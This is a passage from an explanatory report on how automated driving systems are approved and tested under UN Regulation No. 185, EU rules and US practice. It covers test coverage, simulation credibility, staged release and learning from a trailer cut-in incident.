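The global technical regulation was established on 24 June with twelve members in favour, including the United States, China and the EU. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that collects the forum's papers. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It would then enter into force immediately, at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or said they will not apply it yet.

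Regulation No. 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles with systems at level 3 or above. Manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They also need a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and reducing risks. They must test virtually, on a track and on real roads, present a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

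This flexibility suits a technology with very different designs and ODDs, but it leaves manufacturers to set the difficult numbers. No fixed figure defines "competent and careful". Under one proposal for the official guidance, it would be a general concept, and manufacturers would be expected to explain how they determine and apply it. One manufacturer might use the average driver in traffic statistics as its benchmark, including drunk and tired drivers, while another might use an alert driver with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, which is a much harder standard to meet.

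#### Coverage across three kinds of test

*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by Foretellix, which sells software for measuring test coverage, quotes several paragraphs of No. 185. The manufacturer has to describe how it finds and selects scenarios, including normal driving, critical situations and failures. It must also state the metrics and targets it uses to judge whether the tests cover the ODD and its boundaries. The assessor then checks whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Gaps in one kind of test can therefore be acceptable if another kind fills them.

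Road testing is one of the three required kinds of evidence, so Foretellix goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence. However, high mileage is not enough on its own if nobody knows which conditions it covered.

Coverage is easy to overstate. Suppose the ODD has four types of scenario, three kinds of weather and three kinds of light. Four well-chosen tests can include each of these at least once, giving 100% coverage of every list, but they cover only four of the 36 possible combinations. Under a European Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), assessors would examine the surroundings, the driving skills, the scenario types and the traffic rules, as well as how these interact. A footnote adds that none of them can document coverage alone.

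#### Credible simulation and confirmatory tests

For virtual tests, manufacturers have to show that their toolchain, the set of models and programs behind a simulation, is credible. An amendment proposed for the global technical regulation shortly before the vote requires them to document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations. This corresponds to the validity domains in the earlier sections, but for the whole toolchain. A manufacturer could use ISO/PAS 34506 to structure the work. The UN summaries don't give a permitted error either.

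The assessor does not have to rely on the manufacturer's tests and can check a selection of scenarios in confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed that the choice of scenarios should depend on the system, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. The scenarios may lie inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, where the system should refuse to operate or stop safely. Confirmatory tests can be virtual if the toolchain covers the scenario, but a virtual repeat would share any error in the manufacturer's models, so at least some of these tests should use the real car.

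How the assessor picks test cases to repeat on the track matters more than how many they pick. Suppose the real car would fail 100 of the 10,000 test cases it passed in the manufacturer's simulation. An assessor who repeats 20 randomly chosen cases has only an 18% chance of including one of those 100. If half of the 100 are among the 200 passes with the smallest margins, 20 random picks from those 200 have a more than 99% chance of including at least one. The manufacturer therefore has to give the assessor the margins as well as the pass or fail results.

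Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the manufacturer repeats any confirmatory test that suggests a problem. If the result is the same, the manufacturer has to develop a remedy and prove that it works. If not, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. That seems fair, because track results vary, as Fremont and colleagues found with their pedestrian dummy. But a failure that happens once in ten runs will usually not recur in a single repeat, so both sides should agree beforehand on the number of repeats.

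#### What the rules leave unfinished

The forum is due to consider the official guidance and interpretation document for adoption in March 2027, about two months after No. 185 is expected to take effect. Manufacturers who apply early will have to work from a draft. Delegates went through almost 60 change requests to that draft at one meeting in July 2026.

Regulation No. 185 itself has gaps in traceability. In a September 2026 paper, GlobalAutoRegs reports, the United Kingdom listed requirements with no matching assessment and assessments with no matching requirement. In a car project, an auditor would record a missing "tested by" link as a finding. The United Kingdom asked whether to align the two parts, merge them or delete the assessment part.

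Approval also gets complicated when a supplier sells the same driving system to several manufacturers. Britain and its approval authority have considered letting authorities approve the system separately from the car, as they already do with tyres and lights. This would avoid repeating the same audit for every car model. But it is hard to decide which requirements belong to the supplier, and the supplier may withhold information that the manufacturer needs. Somebody would also still have to test the system in each car, as the example of the bumper with metallic paint shows.

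A new working group will deal with such questions. It plans to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

### Simulation under EU rules and driver-assistance rules

The EU already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. These rules do not cover level 3 highway systems, which may still hand over to a driver. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add UN Regulation No. 185 to its approval system soon after the UN procedure ends.

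Driver assistance has a separate regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that steer and brake while the driver keeps watching the road. Its part on the credibility of virtual toolchains uses the same five criteria as the EU regulation: what the simulation can do, how closely it matches measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the assessment.

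| | EU 2022/1426 | UN No. 171 | UN No. 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Fully automated vehicles | Driver assistance | Level 3 and above |
| Who watches the road | The system | The driver | The system |
| Simulated evidence | Allowed if the toolchain is credible | Allowed if the toolchain is credible | One of three kinds of test that must together cover the ODD |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force since September 2024, with new amendments adopted in June 2026 | Adopted by the forum, due to take effect in January 2027 |

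Under these rules, the same simulation can deserve different weight for different systems. If a simulated test fails to reveal that a driver-assistance system reacts late, the driver may still brake, although drivers who rely on the system often react slowly. Nobody is expected to step in for a fully automated vehicle, so an error of 0.3 metres in the simulated gap needs a larger margin than it would for driver assistance.

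The EU criteria are general. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* calls them a useful baseline, but qualitative and oriented more towards certification than scientific rigour. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) has filled in some of the detail. It published its first interpretation of the regulation in 2024, with technical guidance on judging virtual toolchains, and later added guidance on safety management, the authority's own tests and describing the ODD.

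### Practice in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves a car before it goes on sale. As of May 2026, the United States also had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems. It voted for the global technical regulation but has not made it law. In January, the federal road safety agency NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft and on how it could relate to future American measures.

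In July NHTSA began to replace its voluntary guidance from 2017. *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* announces drafts chapter by chapter, and the topics under consideration include safety cases and advanced testing methods. The final document is unlikely before comments close on 31 July 2027, and manufacturers would not have to follow it.

Federal oversight begins mostly after release. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving or level 2 assistance, and in March 2026 the agency sought to extend this requirement with changes. States add their own conditions, and some do not permit commercial operation, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. On 22 July, Transport Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to create a voluntary national programme that would override state rules and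 to raise the limits on the number of vehicles (Holland & Knight, 2026).

A European assessor could therefore demand more cut-in tests before a highway system's first sale. In much of the United States, a manufacturer with the same safety case would decide alone whether to run more tests, and would report any crashes later.

### How companies decide that testing is sufficient

The law leaves much to the manufacturers' judgment, so it matters how they exercise it. For the July 2026 study *In the Driver's Seat*, researchers interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. They found no fixed sequence of tests. Companies adapt their plans to the function, the ODD, the available data, the maturity of the system and what each test bench can do. They judge a simulation's fidelity by its purpose, which is consistent with the earlier sections.

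The interviews yielded 13 challenges, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Challenges | Responses that practitioners described |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Incomplete coverage, unrealistic generated scenarios, databases that lack the variety of real traffic | Adding scenarios from road data and AI tools |
| Fidelity | The reality gap, perception tests, software that changes when engineers adapt it to the car's computer | More realistic simulation, renewed tests after the adaptation |
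| Running the tests | Unstable systems, failures that nobody can reproduce, missing logs, too little time and equipment | Uploading logs from the car, but no general solution for unreproducible failures |
| Deciding | Unclear acceptance criteria, safety arguments for learned components, no comparable benchmarks | Shared benchmarks, but no generally effective solution for the other two |

The companies combine requirements, statistics and experience. One engineer described a staged release with mileage targets. Another uses structured safety arguments but finds it hard to define "safe enough" at the top of the argument, because the answer is partly ethical and legal. A third treats the official certification scenarios as a minimum and human driving statistics as the higher standard. Time and budget also influence when testing stops.

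The sample was only nine people, seven of whom were contacts of the researchers or came from earlier collaborations. Calls on social media recruited nobody, and most participants worked for large companies. Each company had one representative, and the researchers did not inspect any test records. The study can therefore show that these problems exist but not how common they are. Still, the finding about acceptance criteria is plausible, since neither ISO 21448 nor the UN rules set a universal number.

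### Testing on the public or releasing in stages

If nobody can define "sufficient" before release, some uncertainty remains when the cars reach the road. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) objects to how EU Regulation 2022/1426 (not No. 185) deals with this. Eriksson argues that the regulation limits where a system may drive, tests the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts, and continues testing on public roads through monitoring. In Eriksson's view, the approval process therefore never resolves the uncertainty, and the public become subjects in an experiment with no clear end.

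The criticism applies at least as well to No. 185, which openly relies on monitoring after the sale. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules but made a related point. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls them the beginning of an evolving framework, not the definitive validation of the technology.

No approval process could remove all uncertainty about an automated vehicle's safety. Kalra and Paddock's calculation shows that test driving before release cannot prove a low death rate, and simulations cannot reveal errors that their models share. An authority that insisted on certainty would have to ban the technology, including systems that would prevent crashes. Authorities can, however, limit how many people a mistake affects.

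Suppose a hundred cars drive 3.9 million miles, which takes them 65 days of nonstop driving. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the expected number of injuries is three. The manufacturer stops the trial at the seventh injury. If the system is as safe as a human driver, there is about a 3% chance that the trial stops by mistake. If it is four times as dangerous, the expected number is twelve, and the trial stops in about 95% of cases. If the manufacturer had instead sold 100,000 such cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, the dangerous version would injure about 3,100 people in the first year, compared with 770 for human drivers.

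Stages therefore greatly limit the harm, but they don't fully answer Eriksson. Up to seven people would be hurt in the trial, and some of them might be cyclists or other drivers who never agreed to take part. The trial would also provide almost no evidence about deaths, since even the dangerous system would be expected to cause only 0.17 deaths in that distance. And stages help only if someone fixes the stopping rule in advance, because a company that has already announced its national launch will be inclined to discount the seventh injury.

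The strongest version of staged release would therefore need an authority, as well as the manufacturer, to approve the stopping rule, publish the results and decide about the next stage. The system would still have to pass the tests on the right arm of the V before the first stage. Otherwise manufacturers could use public roads to find faults that they could have found quickly in simulation.

### From a field incident back to the left arm

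Monitoring also reveals gaps in the requirements. Suppose a car towing a low, empty trailer cuts in ahead of a customer's vehicle. The end of the trailer is 20 metres away, so the system should be able to avoid a collision. But its sensors detect only the car, which is 4 metres further ahead. The system brakes at 3.8 metres per second squared, enough to stay 2 metres behind the car, and hits the trailer at about 4 metres per second.

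The engineers first need the log, and getting a complete one can be difficult. One practitioner in *In the Driver's Seat* described incomplete logs, manual transfers and restrictions on sending data across borders. Manufacturers also need the log to report significant safety events to the authority, as the UN rules require.

Next the engineers rebuild the cut-in in simulation. If the simulated car also hits the trailer, they can use the simulation to test a fix. If it stops in time, the simulator has a fault too, perhaps a radar model that returns a strong echo from every trailer. In that case, earlier simulated passes with trailers no longer count as evidence, and the engineers can find them through the trace links.

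They then look for the place on the left arm where the mistake began. Here the requirement mentions the distance to "a car" and nobody thought of what it might be towing. The changes run down the V from there:

1. The vehicle requirement now measures the distance to the rearmost point of the other vehicle, including anything it tows.
2. The detection function has to report low trailers within the same 0.3 seconds as cars.
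3. The data specification calls for trailers of different heights and lengths. Showing a recognition rate above 99% again takes 299 independent examples without a miss.
4. The radar supplier receives an order to extend its model to low trailers, with a new validity domain.
5. On the right arm, the engineers add simulated cut-ins with trailers and a track test with a towed dummy, then repeat the older tests that the new software affects.

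Until the update is ready, the manufacturer also has to correct the safety case, because the claim that the system avoids collisions in cut-ins from 20 metres no longer holds. The manufacturer could switch off the function, or make the system treat every car that cuts in as 4 metres closer, which would cause harder braking in ordinary traffic. Excluding trailers from the ODD would not help, since the system can't recognise them.

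In October 2026, Japan pointed out in the UN group that end-to-end networks make it harder to find where a mistake began. It proposed that the group identify the issues before deciding whether these systems need their own requirements.

Engineers would rather learn from a near miss than from a collision. The European Commission presented the same group with a test of warning signs on American recordings of human driving, which contain 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning it ranks a random crash as riskier than a random normal drive about 88% of the time. The time left until a collision scored 0.832. It is unknown whether these measures work as well for automated cars, since software doesn't get impatient and tailgate as human drivers do, and it may fail when the gap looks safe. In the cut-in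 with the trailer, for example, the gap measured by the car's own sensors never fell below 2 metres, so a warning based on that measurement would not have been triggered.
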